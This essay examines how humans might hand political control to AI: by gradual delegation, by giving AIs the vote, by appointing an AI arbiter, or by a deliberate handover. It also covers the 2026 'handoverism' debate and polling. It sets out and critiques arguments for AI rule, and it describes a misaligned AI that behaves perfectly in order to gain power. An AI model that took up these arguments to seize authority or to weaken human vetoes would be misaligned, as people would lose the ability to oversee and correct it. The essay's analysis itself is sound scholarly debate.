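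Dependence then makes delegation harder to reverse. A tax office that delegated its assessments two years ago can rehire the people who used to make them. After twenty years those people have retired, the rules may have become too long for a person to apply, and banks and welfare offices expect an answer within seconds. Connections between delegated tasks add to the difficulty. Ten tasks have up to 45 links between pairs and twenty have up to 190, so the work of taking everything back can grow much faster than the number of tasks.

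*Types of Handoff to AIs* takes its example of the final stage from the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*. America's superintelligent AIs are under orders to obey a human oversight committee. They negotiate a complex treaty with their Chinese counterparts, and the committee doesn't object. Whenever it objected in the past, the AIs patiently explained why it was wrong and its members came to agree, so objecting only caused a delay. A commenter on the draft pointed out that a president who makes every decision himself but relies entirely on an AI's briefings is in a similar position.

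Companies that build AI are already quickly delegating more of their work to it. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) cites an Anthropic figure that Claude leads 26% of the company's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People at Anthropic can still stop that work, so they have not lost control, but the increase shows that an organisation can hand over a large share of its most important work in less than a year.

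In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to run them. Firms needed workers and customers. Governments needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. If AI does this work more cheaply, a government can live on taxes from AI companies and has less reason to care what its citizens want. People can still vote and choose what to buy, but their choices have less influence. Losing influence in one area also leads to losing it in others, since whoever gains economic power can use it to change laws and shape opinion. The argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap in AI abilities or on AI that seeks power.

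*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a similar erosion of control but puts more emphasis on speed. As AI-run businesses and armed forces become faster and more complex, only other AIs can manage them, so each delegation creates a need for the next. Eventually people would be unable to remove AI from essential services without risking a collapse.

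People with obedient, superintelligent advisers could ask them where this process was leading. The advisers would see the danger and could help design a way out. This would help a council that governed alone and wanted to stay in charge. It would help much less if the council had rivals, because each would still lose by stopping first, even if everyone understood where the process led.

Delegation has the least definite point of no return of the four routes. A society willing to accept enough hardship could in principle switch the systems off and relearn how to govern, so the yearly chance of regaining control falls far without reaching zero. In practice, control is gone once switching the systems off would cause more hardship than any government would accept.

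### Whether AI could run a whole administration

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi objected in May 2026 that AI cannot replace human administration as a whole. Their objection is worth taking seriously because officials do much more than turn information into decisions. They persuade farmers to fill in forms honestly, settle quarrels between departments, and take the blame when a policy fails. An AI that learned about the country only from official records would also inherit their errors and evasions.

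AI could hold final authority without replacing the officials who carry out its decisions. In *AI 2040*, even presidents keep their jobs. Similarly, in about 1900, roughly a thousand members of the Indian Civil Service, nearly all of them British, governed close to 300 million people, while Indians did most of the administration.

The objection is stronger against *Gradual Disempowerment*, which depends on governments no longer needing people. If governments still need millions of officials, those officials could strike, leak or refuse orders. British rule in India, for example, became harder to sustain as more Indians withdrew their cooperation. The officials' power would depend largely on whether they could act together. If an AI government needed a million officials but could easily replace any one of them, a few refusals would do little to threaten it.

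"Cannot" may also prove too strong, since AI systems are improving so fast. The jump at Anthropic from under 1% to 26% is only weak evidence of this, though, because people can test most AI research by running it, whereas the flaws in a bad court reform may take a decade to show.

### Political rights for AIs

A legislature, court or referendum could also give AIs the vote, perhaps because people had come to believe that AIs have interests that deserve representation. Because AIs can be copied, they could eventually outnumber human voters. The change might still look small at first, since each AI would get only the vote that every adult citizen already has.

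Suppose a country with 100 million human voters gives the vote to 100,000 AIs, and the number of AIs doubles every year. Changing the constitution requires two thirds of the votes. After nine years there are 51 million AI voters, just over a third of the total, and they can block any attempt to take their votes away. After ten years they are a majority. After eleven they have more than two thirds of the votes and could rewrite the constitution without any human support.

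On this route the point of no return comes at year nine, while people are still a large majority. It also comes suddenly, since after five years the AIs would have only 3% of the vote, and a politician who raised the alarm then might sound absurd.

These figures assume that the AIs all vote the same way. A varied population of AIs might split between parties as people do, and human voters would still matter. But copies of one system would probably agree much more often than people do, and whoever controlled the copying could add votes by making more copies. The country could limit the number of AI voters or give all copies of a system one vote between them. It would then have to decide how different two copies must become before they count as two citizens, and AI voters would help make that decision.

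AIs could also gain political influence without the vote. If they could own property, sue and donate to campaigns, they might end up owning most of a fast-growing economy and use that wealth to influence human voters. Legislators could repeal these rights for longer than they could repeal AI voting rights, because only humans would vote, but their largest donors would oppose repeal.

### An AI arbiter between rivals

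Rival governments might each accept an AI's authority because they distrust each other more than they distrust the AI. *Types of Handoff to AIs* describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to respect each other's sovereignty forever. Because neither can count on the other's future leaders to keep the promise, both might rely on an AI trained to keep it. The draft's alternative is a permanent arms race in robots, weapons of mass destruction and AI-driven persuasion.

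Governments would negotiate this grant, which might at first let the arbiter only inspect data centres and report violations. Reports don't stop a government that has decided to cheat, so the parties would have reason to let the arbiter impose penalties. They would then have reason to give it enough force to impose those penalties on either side, after which neither country could withdraw on its own.

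The bargain is worth having because neither government can leave it. The arbiter would not protect America if China could switch it off, and the same is true in reverse. The two governments could still keep a joint power to dismiss the arbiter. That would preserve only weak human control, since each side would need its rival's consent to leave, and whichever side was doing better under the arrangement would rarely agree.

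The arbiter's task could also grow. To prevent a surprise attack, it would have to watch laboratories and factories as well as armies. It might conclude that the greatest threat to the treaty was an election that a nationalist looked likely to win. Its duty to keep the peace permanently is narrow, but almost everything in politics could affect that peace, so the treaty would have to specify which threats the arbiter must tolerate.

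Rival countries or companies might let AIs negotiate for them. Alexander expects that by the end of the alignment work, they will have given their values to AIs, which will settle conflicts through economic bargaining that people cannot follow. People would then be unable to check the agreements, even though they chose the AIs that negotiated them.

### How far a choice made under competition is voluntary

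Competition is a reason to delegate to AI as well as to accept an arbiter. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report from the Canadian think tank CIGI, lists among AI's risks both the decline of countries that adopt it too slowly and the displacement of people from decision-making where adoption goes too far. A government may be unable to avoid both risks, whatever pace of adoption it chooses.

Suppose two armies must each decide whether to keep human approval of every strike. If both keep it, each values the result at 3. If both drop it, each gets 2. If only one drops it, that army gets 4, because it can fire first, and the other gets 1. Each general does better by dropping human approval, whatever the other does. Both therefore drop it voluntarily and get 2, although they would have preferred that both keep it and get 3.

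A government that hands its defences to AI because its rival has done so is in a similar position to the sea captain Aristotle described, who throws his cargo overboard in a storm. No captain would do this for its own sake, but any sensible one would do it to save the ship, and Aristotle concluded that such acts are mixed but closer to voluntary ones. Unlike the captain and the storm, the governments create the danger for each other, and they could reduce it by agreeing to hold back, if each could verify that the other had done so.

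One test is whether the controllers would still hand over authority if their rivals were verifiably holding back. If so, the decision reflects what they think of AI; otherwise it mostly reflects the rivalry. The handover in *AI 2040* partly passes this test. The two countries end their race and spend about a decade on alignment first, but a main reason they hand over authority is the fear that their deal will break down and the race will start again.

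Many of the people involved talk as if they had no choice. Teslo quotes an employee of a large AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, but he thought nobody could now stop superintelligence and saw no alternative. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an essay on the public dispute that broke out that autumn, quotes an OpenAI employee who writes as roon. Roon says that whatever an organisation's original goal, it converges on bringing AI about faster and "giving more of oneself to it".

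A choice made under pressure can still be the right one, as the captain's was, but it is weaker evidence than a free choice that people wanted what they chose. They would also have more reason to ask for their authority back once the pressure eased, and if the grant were irrevocable, they couldn't get it back.

### Representatives and aristocrats

Defenders of a handover can argue that an AI government would be a more capable parliament, and that people already live under decisions they do not make. Voters elect representatives who know more than they do about most laws and follow their own judgement, and voters cannot overrule them on any particular vote.

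Handing authority to an AI is comparable to electing representatives only if people can renew or withdraw the grant. Representatives have to face the voters again, and a parliament generally cannot prevent the next one from repealing its laws. Representatives also depend on the people they govern. A prime minister who refused to leave after losing an election would need soldiers and officials to keep obeying her, and they might refuse because they have families and opinions of their own. An AI that ran the army and the civil service would not need anyone's obedience. Voters can also judge a representative against rivals of roughly equal ability, which they could not easily do with an AI far more capable than any person.

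Some ruling classes have also given up power without being ruined by it. On the night of 4 August 1789, French nobles in the National Assembly proposed ending their own feudal privileges. In 1911 Britain's House of Lords voted by 131 to 114 to give up its veto over most laws. Japan's regional lords returned their lands to the emperor in 1869, and the government abolished their domains two years later. Few people today wish that these aristocrats had kept their power. Perhaps humans are likewise attached to a privilege that their descendants will be glad to have lost.

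These cases are less voluntary than they look. Peasants were burning châteaux in the summer of 1789, and the Lords voted under a threat that the king would create enough new peers to outvote them. Even so, the cases support the idea that rulers under pressure may choose to concede while they can still bargain over the terms.

The larger difference is that French nobles who lost their privileges became citizens, with much the same rights as the people who had gained from the change. Their grandchildren could vote, stand for office and marry into the families that had replaced their own. The nobles kept enough influence that in 1825 the government compensated those who had lost land in the Revolution. People who handed final authority to AI would get a comparable place in the new order only if the AI gave them one. They could not count on merging with their successors over a few generations,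 and no humans would remain outside the arrangement to take their side.

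## The arguments for and against a deliberate handover

People might accept those terms if they had enough reason to trust the AI. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a philosophy blogger, argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should one day accept them. The blogger wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought. It proposes letting AIs make most high-stakes decisions and keep revising their moral views as they learn.

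### The case for a handover

The argument has four main steps:

1. Future AIs could have better character and judgement than people, and could decide much faster.
2. People who stay in charge will keep making grave moral errors, and good advice will not prevent the worst of them.
3. The future could contain far more minds than the present, so those errors could do more harm than any in history.
4. People should therefore hand the most important decisions to AIs, once the AIs have met certain conditions.

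One argument for a handover is that AIs could have better character than people, because evolution shaped people with no regard for morality, while the companies that train AIs can aim at virtue directly. Bentham's Bulldog thinks AIs are already friendlier and more reflective than people, and would generally prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents if Claude were coherent enough to hold the office. Better judgement would help with problems such as dividing the resources of space without wasting them on competition. AIs' speed would matter if a threat spread faster than any person could respond.

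Almost every past society practised something that people now find appalling, such as slavery or judicial torture, so it would be suspicious if today's societies were the first to make no such moral errors. The author's main candidates are the neglect of wild animals, which suffer in enormous numbers, and the future treatment of digital minds, meaning conscious beings that run on computers. An AI adviser could point these errors out, but people often go on doing what they believe is wrong. For example, many who conclude that they shouldn't eat meat still eat it. Advice would also tend to correct only the errors that people least mind giving up.

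Bentham's Bulldog compares three futures. In the best one, the right moral values guide how people and AIs use the universe's resources. In the second, a compromise between reasonable moral views guides their use. In the third, nobody guides their use, and the author expects human control to lead to this future. The author guesses that the compromise future has less than a tenth of the value of the best one, and the unguided future less than a tenth of the value of the compromise.

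On those guesses, human control would achieve less than 1% of what is possible, so even a handover with a 2% chance of the best future and a 98% chance of a worthless one would be at least twice as good on average. The author does not recommend that gamble and wants strong evidence of safety first. But the argument relies heavily on ratios that nobody can check.

An AI that optimised the world for the wrong moral theory could also do worse than people who never optimised it. The essay gives an example. According to totalism, the best population is the one with the most total welfare, even if each life is barely worth living. According to critical-level theories, an extra life improves the world only if its welfare passes some threshold. A totalist's ideal world might therefore be actively bad on a critical-level view. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that if there is no moral truth to find, the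 AI should act as a parliament of moral theories would, with each theory given seats in proportion to the support it would have after people thought carefully. This would reduce the danger, unless the AI wrongly concluded that it had found the moral truth.

The author sets six conditions for handing over most critical decisions:

- Alignment: there is strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims.
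- Philosophical ability: they care about moral truth and reason about it at least as well as the best human philosophers.
- Openness to revision: they change their values in response to evidence and have no wish to fix their present ones permanently.
- Coherence: their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
- Intelligence: they are clever enough for the decisions in question, and vastly cleverer than people before they take over most of them.
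- Testing: they have done well at smaller jobs, such as running a company, and people have spent a period making major decisions in consultation with them.

In *Against Against Handover*, Alexander also treats the state as a service provider whose job is to keep people safe, settle their disputes and maintain the roads. If that is all people want from it, they have no more reason to insist on running it themselves than on running the electricity company, and they should welcome an AI that does the job better.

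### Whether anyone could tell that the AI was safe

Suppose the council of twelve starts out 90% confident that its adviser is aligned, and the adviser then behaves perfectly for forty years. An aligned AI would do that, but so might a misaligned one that saw good behaviour as the way to gain power. If 90% of misaligned AIs would behave perfectly for that long, the record should raise the council's confidence only to about 91%. If just 1% would, its confidence should rise to 99.9%. The council therefore needs to know how often a misaligned AI would behave this well, which it can't learn from the adviser's record alone.

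Bentham's Bulldog replies that this is a reason to delay a handover, not to rule one out. In 500 years, the author writes, people will either know whether they have solved alignment or be dead. The reasoning is that a hostile superintelligence able to destroy or disempower humanity would have done so by then.

A planned handover weakens that evidence. An AI that expects to receive power peacefully in forty years has little reason to risk seizing it now, so its patience would show little about its motives. Interpretability research offers a better way to check an AI's aims because it tries to identify them from the AI's internal workings rather than its behaviour. If it became good enough to expose aims that an AI was trying to conceal, this objection would be much weaker.

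The problem is harder if the AI is open to revising its values, because the council would be testing its present values, but later generations would live under whatever values it reached by reflection. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to leaving the world to future generations, whose views nobody can predict either. But children share their parents' basic needs and spend years depending on them. An AI might reason its way to conclusions that would be terrible for beings who need food, sleep and company, and it would not have to live with the results.

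An AI's philosophical ability would be just as hard to verify. One proposal is to survey philosophers and build tests, but it also calls for AIs that sometimes hold moral views no person holds. If an AI disagreed with the philosophers, they could not easily tell whether it had made a discovery or a mistake. They might ask for its arguments. If the arguments convinced them, people could adopt the new view without handing over any power. Otherwise, people would have to take the conclusion on trust.

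The author would answer that people can accept a moral argument and still not act on it. That is true, and it means the case for handover depends more on weakness of will than on ignorance. People can deal with weakness of will and still stay in charge. For example, a government that expects to give in to lobbyists can set up an independent regulator and abolish it later if it does badly.

### Whether people should keep a veto

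If an AI gives better advice than anyone else, people could let it advise them but keep the final say. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this compromise would waste much of the benefit, because when people and a wiser AI disagree, the AI will usually be right. Similarly, letting an amateur veto the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, would not improve his play.

An amateur with a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves shares his goal of winning. In politics, people also disagree about goals, and an AI's skill at reaching a goal doesn't settle which one to choose. The harm a veto does also depends on when people use it. An amateur who blocked every unfamiliar move would ruin Carlsen's game, but one who could only stop him from losing on purpose would rarely weaken his play. A council could similarly leave most decisions to its AI adviser and keep a veto over the few it could never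 reverse.

The argument from speed is strongest in an emergency. If a missile is two minutes away, a committee has no time to decide what to do. But people can decide in advance what a system may do in those two minutes, as they already do for automatic brakes and stock-market trading halts. The system then handles the response, while people keep the authority to change the rules. This arrangement fails if events stay so fast that people never have time to review the rules. AIs might themselves cause that acceleration, which would give people who wanted to stay in charge a reason to slow it down.

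Moral errors that people don't want to correct are a more serious worry. British campaigners formed a committee against the slave trade in 1787, and Parliament abolished the trade in 1807, although it was very profitable. People can therefore give up a profitable wrong because of moral argument, and good AI advice might help them do it sooner. Defenders of a handover can point out that slavery had existed for thousands of years before that, and that animals and digital minds may find it harder than enslaved people did to campaign for themselves. The value of a human veto depends on whether people would use it more often to block an AI's mistakes or to protect their own mistakes.

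### Whether self-government matters apart from its results

The comparison with an electricity company supports Alexander's case less than it seems to. Dissatisfied customers can change supplier or complain to a regulator, but after a complete handover there would be no other supplier and no regulator the AI had to obey. If the state is a service provider, people have as much reason to insist on a contract they can cancel as they do to try a better provider.

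People may also value governing themselves for its own sake. A cancer patient usually knows much less than her doctor about which treatment would work best, yet she can refuse it, and most people think she should be able to. Bentham's Bulldog, by contrast, finds it plausible that democratic participation matters only for its results, and argues that nobody thinks researchers need democratic approval from people who know nothing about cancer before deciding which treatments to develop. Most voters likewise know little about what they vote on, and adults already deny children the vote.

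Both examples are weaker than they seem. Researchers who choose which treatments to develop don't decide who has to take them. Children can't vote only until they grow up, and adults limit children's choices partly to prepare them to make their own. A permanent handover would place similar limits on humanity but never lift them.

The better reply is that a patient who refuses treatment mainly risks her own life, while governments make decisions for other people. A majority has no right to mistreat a minority merely because it values deciding for itself. If human rule would cause vast suffering among animals or digital minds, the value of self-government might not justify it. Someone can value self-government for its own sake and still think other things matter more, so the disagreement depends partly on how bad human rule would be and how confident anyone can be that AI rule would be better.

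### Hobbes, Rousseau and Mill on giving up freedom

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes made the classic case for surrendering power permanently. Without a common ruler, he argued, people live in constant fear, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others. Each person therefore has reason to give up the right of self-government to a sovereign, provided everyone else does too. The subjects make this agreement with one another, not with the sovereign, so the sovereign cannot break it and the subjects have no right to cancel it.

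Hobbes noticed that kings live with one another in the same lawless condition as people without a government, but he thought this was tolerable because the kings' subjects could still work and prosper. Nuclear weapons have made it much less tolerable. His reasoning therefore gives some support to a limited handover like the one in *AI 2040*, where an AI guards the missiles and people keep ordinary politics. It gives less support to handing over everything else, because citizens of a working state already have most of the protection Hobbes wanted for them.

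Hobbes also relied on facts about human rulers. A king, he wrote, cannot be rich or secure if his subjects are poor or too weak to fight for him, so his private interest matches theirs. An AI that ran its own factories and army would not need people in this way. It might care about them anyway, but their safety would then depend on its alignment, not on the shared interest Hobbes described. He also held that subjects owe obedience only while the sovereign can protect them, and that nobody can give up the right to resist being killed. That right would be useless against a superintelligence. In 1689, John Locke mocked the idea of accepting an absolute ruler for protection from other people, comparing it to guarding against polecats and foxes but thinking it safe to be eaten by lions.

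In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau answered Hobbes that prisoners also live in peace, but that does not make a dungeon desirable. He argued that a people that simply promises to obey stops being a people, because it no longer has a will of its own. His argument would rule out a complete handover to AI, but it would also rule out much that most people accept today, including government by elected representatives. He thought the English were free only while electing members of Parliament and were slaves once the election was over.

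Rousseau wrote that finding the best laws for a nation would take a superior intelligence that understood human passions without feeling any of them. That is very close to what people hope for from an aligned AI. But he let this lawgiver only draft laws, and left the power to adopt them with the people. He would presumably have let the council's adviser write a constitution but not rule.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the law should not enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery. He reasoned that society respects a person's choices for the sake of his freedom, which this contract would end. His objection to giving up all future choice in a single act also applies to handing control to an AI, but only if people could not later take it back. The objection holds even though people under a benevolent AI would not be slaves and might have more freedom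 in their daily lives than they do now.

Two years later, in *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill examined the saying that despotism would be the best form of government if people could be sure of a good despot. He assumed a despot with superhuman mental energy who achieved excellent results, then asked what sort of people would develop under such a ruler. He answered that they would become passive, because people who cannot affect public decisions have little reason to think about them.

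The example of today's voters weakens that argument somewhat. One vote among a hundred million almost never changes a result, and many citizens barely follow politics, yet they stay active as parents, scientists, musicians and neighbours. They might stay just as active under an AI government. Mill valued juries and local offices because they give ordinary people real decisions to make. An AI government could leave those in place, but it could not give people the experience of being responsible for their society's largest choices.

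Mill also made an exception that defenders of a handover could use. He thought despotism was legitimate over peoples he called barbarians, if it aimed at their improvement. The exception covered British rule in India, and Mill worked for the East India Company for 35 years. Defenders could argue that all of humanity is in the same position relative to a superintelligence. But Mill meant the exception to end once people could improve through free and equal discussion, which people now can. Colonial rulers also decided for themselves when their subjects were ready for self-government, and they were usually slow to grant it. At most, the exception would justify a temporary AI guardian that prepared people to govern without it.

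### Who would have to consent

Defenders of a handover usually imagine humanity choosing it, but Teslo finds it difficult to see where most of humanity would give its consent. *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (Torres, 2026) similarly complains that AI companies already deploy extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent. A company or a single government could build an AI capable of ruling everyone, but neither has any standing to accept its rule on everyone's behalf.

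A worldwide referendum would be fairer but would not remove the difficulty. People who lose an ordinary vote have a reason to accept the result because they can try to win the next one, but an irrevocable handover would rule out another vote. Requiring unanimity would let any one person block the handover, and if only one person in a thousand refused, that would be about eight million people. A very large majority, a long delay and a second vote by the next generation would all strengthen the claim to consent, but those who still objected would live under a permanent government they had never accepted.

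Bentham's Bulldog offers a different justification, which is that people have reason to pursue whatever they would care about after ideal reflection. For example, someone about to drink poison by mistake has reason not to, because she would refuse it if she knew what it was. On this view, an AI that worked out what people would care about and acted on it would be serving their deeper wishes even when they objected.

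The woman with the glass already wants to live, and the new information helps her do what she wants. Moral reflection, however, might replace her aims with ones she now finds repellent. In a 1958 lecture, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned that rulers who claim to know what people's "real" selves want can use this to ignore what actual people say. An AI could use its account of idealised humanity as the same excuse, and people would have no independent way to check that account. The argument gives people a reason to listen to the AI, but it doesn't show that they have consented.

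The most ambitious reply from Bentham's Bulldog is that human control would exclude far more beings than AI control would. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans. If people refuse to share power with them, nearly everyone who ever lives may have no say. Bentham's Bulldog writes that the only way to prevent a handover in such a world is to disenfranchise the digital minds.

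Instead of handing over control, people who doubt that they could treat digital minds fairly could decide not to create billions of them, since beings who never exist lose no vote. The argument for a handover is strongest once digital minds are numerous, or if people cannot prevent others from making them. It also depends on whether such minds can be conscious at all. For now, it is a reason to decide very carefully whether to create them, while people still can.

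The author also suggests dividing the universe, with people running the solar system and AIs using the rest of space for whatever does the most good. Since most people care little about distant galaxies, both sides might get nearly everything they want. But the AIs would soon have far more resources than people, who could keep the solar system only as long as the AIs let them.

### People not yet born

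Rousseau objected to permanent surrender because, even if a man could give away his own freedom, he could not give away his children's. In 1689, the English Parliament submitted itself and its posterity to William and Mary "for ever". A century later, Thomas Paine called such attempts to govern from beyond the grave a form of tyranny.

Every lasting institution binds future generations to some extent, but people born after a complete handover would need the AI's permission to change the arrangement. Germany's constitution of 1949, by comparison, forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, and few Germans object to having inherited it. They or their descendants could still adopt an entirely new constitution without anyone else's permission.

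Bentham's Bulldog points out that keeping humans in power can also have irreversible results, since people have sometimes locked in harmful institutions for a very long time, and asks why it should be less risky to leave power with humans, who might later pass it to AI, than to give it to AI, which might later pass it back. The difference is that people in power can choose a handover at any time, but after a complete handover only the AI can choose to reverse it. Bentham's Bulldog accepts some of this, and would want an early handover to include a legal process for taking power back, such as a constitutional convention, though the AI might have to agree to honour it.

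Keeping the choice open also delays the benefits of a good handover, but waiting can still be better on average. Suppose a good handover is worth 100, permanent human control 60 and a handover to a misaligned AI 0, and the council puts the chance of misalignment at 5%. Handing over now is worth 95 on average. If fifty more years of testing would expose four out of five misaligned AIs, and people would keep control in those cases, waiting is worth 97.4. This figure leaves out the benefits lost during the fifty years, but they are a small share of the total if the future is long enough.

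But if people have a 0.1% chance each year of destroying civilisation in the meantime, waiting is worth only 92.6, and the council should hand over now. At 0.01% a year, waiting is worth 96.9, and the council should wait. The case for handing over early is therefore strongest if the world is very dangerous under human rule and further testing would reveal little. However, anyone who thinks further testing would reveal little should also be less confident that the AI is aligned today.

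Bentham's Bulldog also argues that human values will change enormously over long periods unless someone locks them in, which would be frightening. If the ancient Egyptians had done so, they would have imposed their values on everyone since. The distant future will therefore seem alien whoever governs, and Bentham's Bulldog would rather have careful reflection guide the change than leave it to whichever values spread best. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects human control to preserve today's values, but it doesn't address the concern of those who want later generations to be free to work out their own.

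### The dispute over handoverism in late 2026

These arguments reached a much wider audience in the autumn of 2026. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) describes a widespread belief in the AI industry that machines will inevitably replace people as the main force directing society. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, first presented the essay as a Harvard lecture on 22 October and published it on 18 November, noting that the views were his own. He told the audience that people share this belief because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He said he despised it, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

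As evidence, Ball said that people who held this belief five or ten years ago would have expected far more unemployment than there is, had they been told what AI can do today. That is a reasonable point about their forecasting record, but it shows little about AIs more capable than today's. He also said that he would change his mind if AI-run companies began to beat human competitors, and that many basic principles of liberalism might then have to be abandoned.

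The word "handoverism" spread in November. Teslo published her essay on the 11th, and the investor Bill Gurley brought the term to more readers on the 16th. On the 20th, Parekh defined it as the idea that humanity "will, or should" hand control of its future to AI. Teslo, who had moved to San Francisco three weeks before publishing her essay, informally estimated that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supported a handover, and she thought support was higher inside AI companies. Her estimate did not come from a survey, so it is best treated as a sign that the view is common in those circles.

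On 25 November, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. She also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

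Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes his view that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination" to become safer or more efficient. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control for commercial and political advantage while building much the same products. Axios stood by its report.

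Connor Williams challenged the denial on 5 December 2026 in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*. Williams considers it reasonable to infer that Amodei supports a handover from his writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. A day earlier, Mowshowitz had compared the denial with Amodei's public record and found it consistent with what Amodei has said for years. The Axios article had also mentioned a company slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz traced the slide to a 2023 presentation and doubted that it had received full corporate approval.

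Both sides have concluded more than the evidence supports. Some Anthropic staff may well favour a handover while their chief executive opposes one, so the report about employees and his denial can both be true. His remarks about life-critical decisions fit his distinction between governing and completing tasks, but that distinction would become hard to maintain if AIs did most of the tasks that make up governing.

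Executives at rival companies also opposed a handover. OpenAI's Sam Altman called it a "terrible idea", and Meta's Alexandr Wang wrote that people should not be okay with it. Their companies compete with Anthropic, and Mills reports that some AI leaders fear talk of a handover will feed a public backlash, so the statements are weak evidence of what the companies will do. Researchers have objected too. According to Mowshowitz, Jan Leike, who joined Anthropic in 2024 to work on alignment, disavowed the silent consensus.

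Mowshowitz himself calls handover deeply unwanted but doubts that anyone has a workable alternative. He thinks every other plan he knows of is worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence. He praises the computer scientist Boaz Barak for proposing that people use monitoring and trustworthy AIs to keep dangerous ones in check. But the plan needs a limit on how fast AI progresses, and Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one. Even if Mowshowitz is right about existing plans, a better one may still be possible, and he says it would be really good for someone to find one.

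### What Americans think

Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, asked a representative sample of just over 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo (2026) summarised the results in *Building an unpopular world* on 28 November. The table stays close to her wording because small differences matter.

| Position | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
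| Want humans making all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all | 45% |

More people want humans to make all major decisions than reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 9% wanted humans to make those decisions but did not reject living in such a world. Some of them may have been undecided, or may have thought an AI could run the world while people made the major decisions.

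Other polls also show how much answers depend on the question. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, which seems to conflict with the 58% who would push the button. People may have chosen the button because pressing it would require nothing of them and would leave them the AI they already have. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five differently worded national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. These polls asked about speed rather than who should govern, and someone could want slower progress so that a later handover would be safer.

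In late September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a possible threat to human survival from AI. They worried much more about people using AI to harm others. Alexander's case for *AI 2040* starts from a similar fear of what people will do with power, but most respondents to the Blue Rose poll rejected the remedy.

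The polls are good evidence that Americans do not want a handover now. But Americans are only about 4% of humanity, and most respondents have had little reason to think about the question in detail. Opinion could also change after decades of good AI government on a smaller scale. A government that wanted a handover could not treat that possibility as consent, though, and would still have to ask the public.

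### Likely, unavoidable and good

Definitions of handoverism that include both "will" and "should" combine a prediction with a recommendation. A third claim, that nobody can prevent a handover, often accompanies these two. Someone can accept the prediction or the third claim without accepting the recommendation, and people in the dispute combine the three differently.

| Who | Will a handover happen? | Could people avoid it? | Would it be good? |
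|---|---|---|---|
| Bentham's Bulldog | Probably, in the long run | Probably not forever | Yes, under the six conditions |
| The AI company employee Teslo quotes | Yes | No | It is not his preference, but it is better than extinction |
| Mowshowitz | This or something worse, if anyone builds superintelligence | Yes, by not building it | No |
| Ball | Not necessarily | Yes | No |

Whether a handover is likely and whether it would be good are separate questions, and evidence on one often doesn't help answer the other. Competition between companies makes a handover more likely, but it doesn't make one good. Similarly, the wisdom of a future AI doesn't show that anyone will hand power to it. Amodei's denial was about what people should do, so it is compatible with almost any forecast of what they will do.

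The claim that a handover is unavoidable should also specify when it would happen and who is unable to prevent it. If human control has a constant chance of ending each year, it will end eventually, but that could take a century or ten thousand years, and people can affect how long. A single company may be unable to prevent a handover because its rivals would carry on without it, but all the companies together could. Mowshowitz quotes Teslo as saying that some people in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. That is a coordination problem, which governments can sometimes solve.

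Believing that a handover is unavoidable can also make it more likely. Engineers who hold this belief have little reason to work on ways for people to stay in charge, and ministers who hold it may settle for negotiating the terms. If enough of them think this way, nobody will develop the alternatives, and the handover will seem to have been inevitable.

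## How AI advice could persuade the people in charge

Engineers and ministers who believe that a handover is unavoidable mostly got that belief from other people. The council of twelve would hear the argument from its AI adviser, which also writes its briefings and answers its questions. If the adviser convinced the members that people should not govern, human control could end even though no one had planned a handover.

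### How an adviser could change a council's mind

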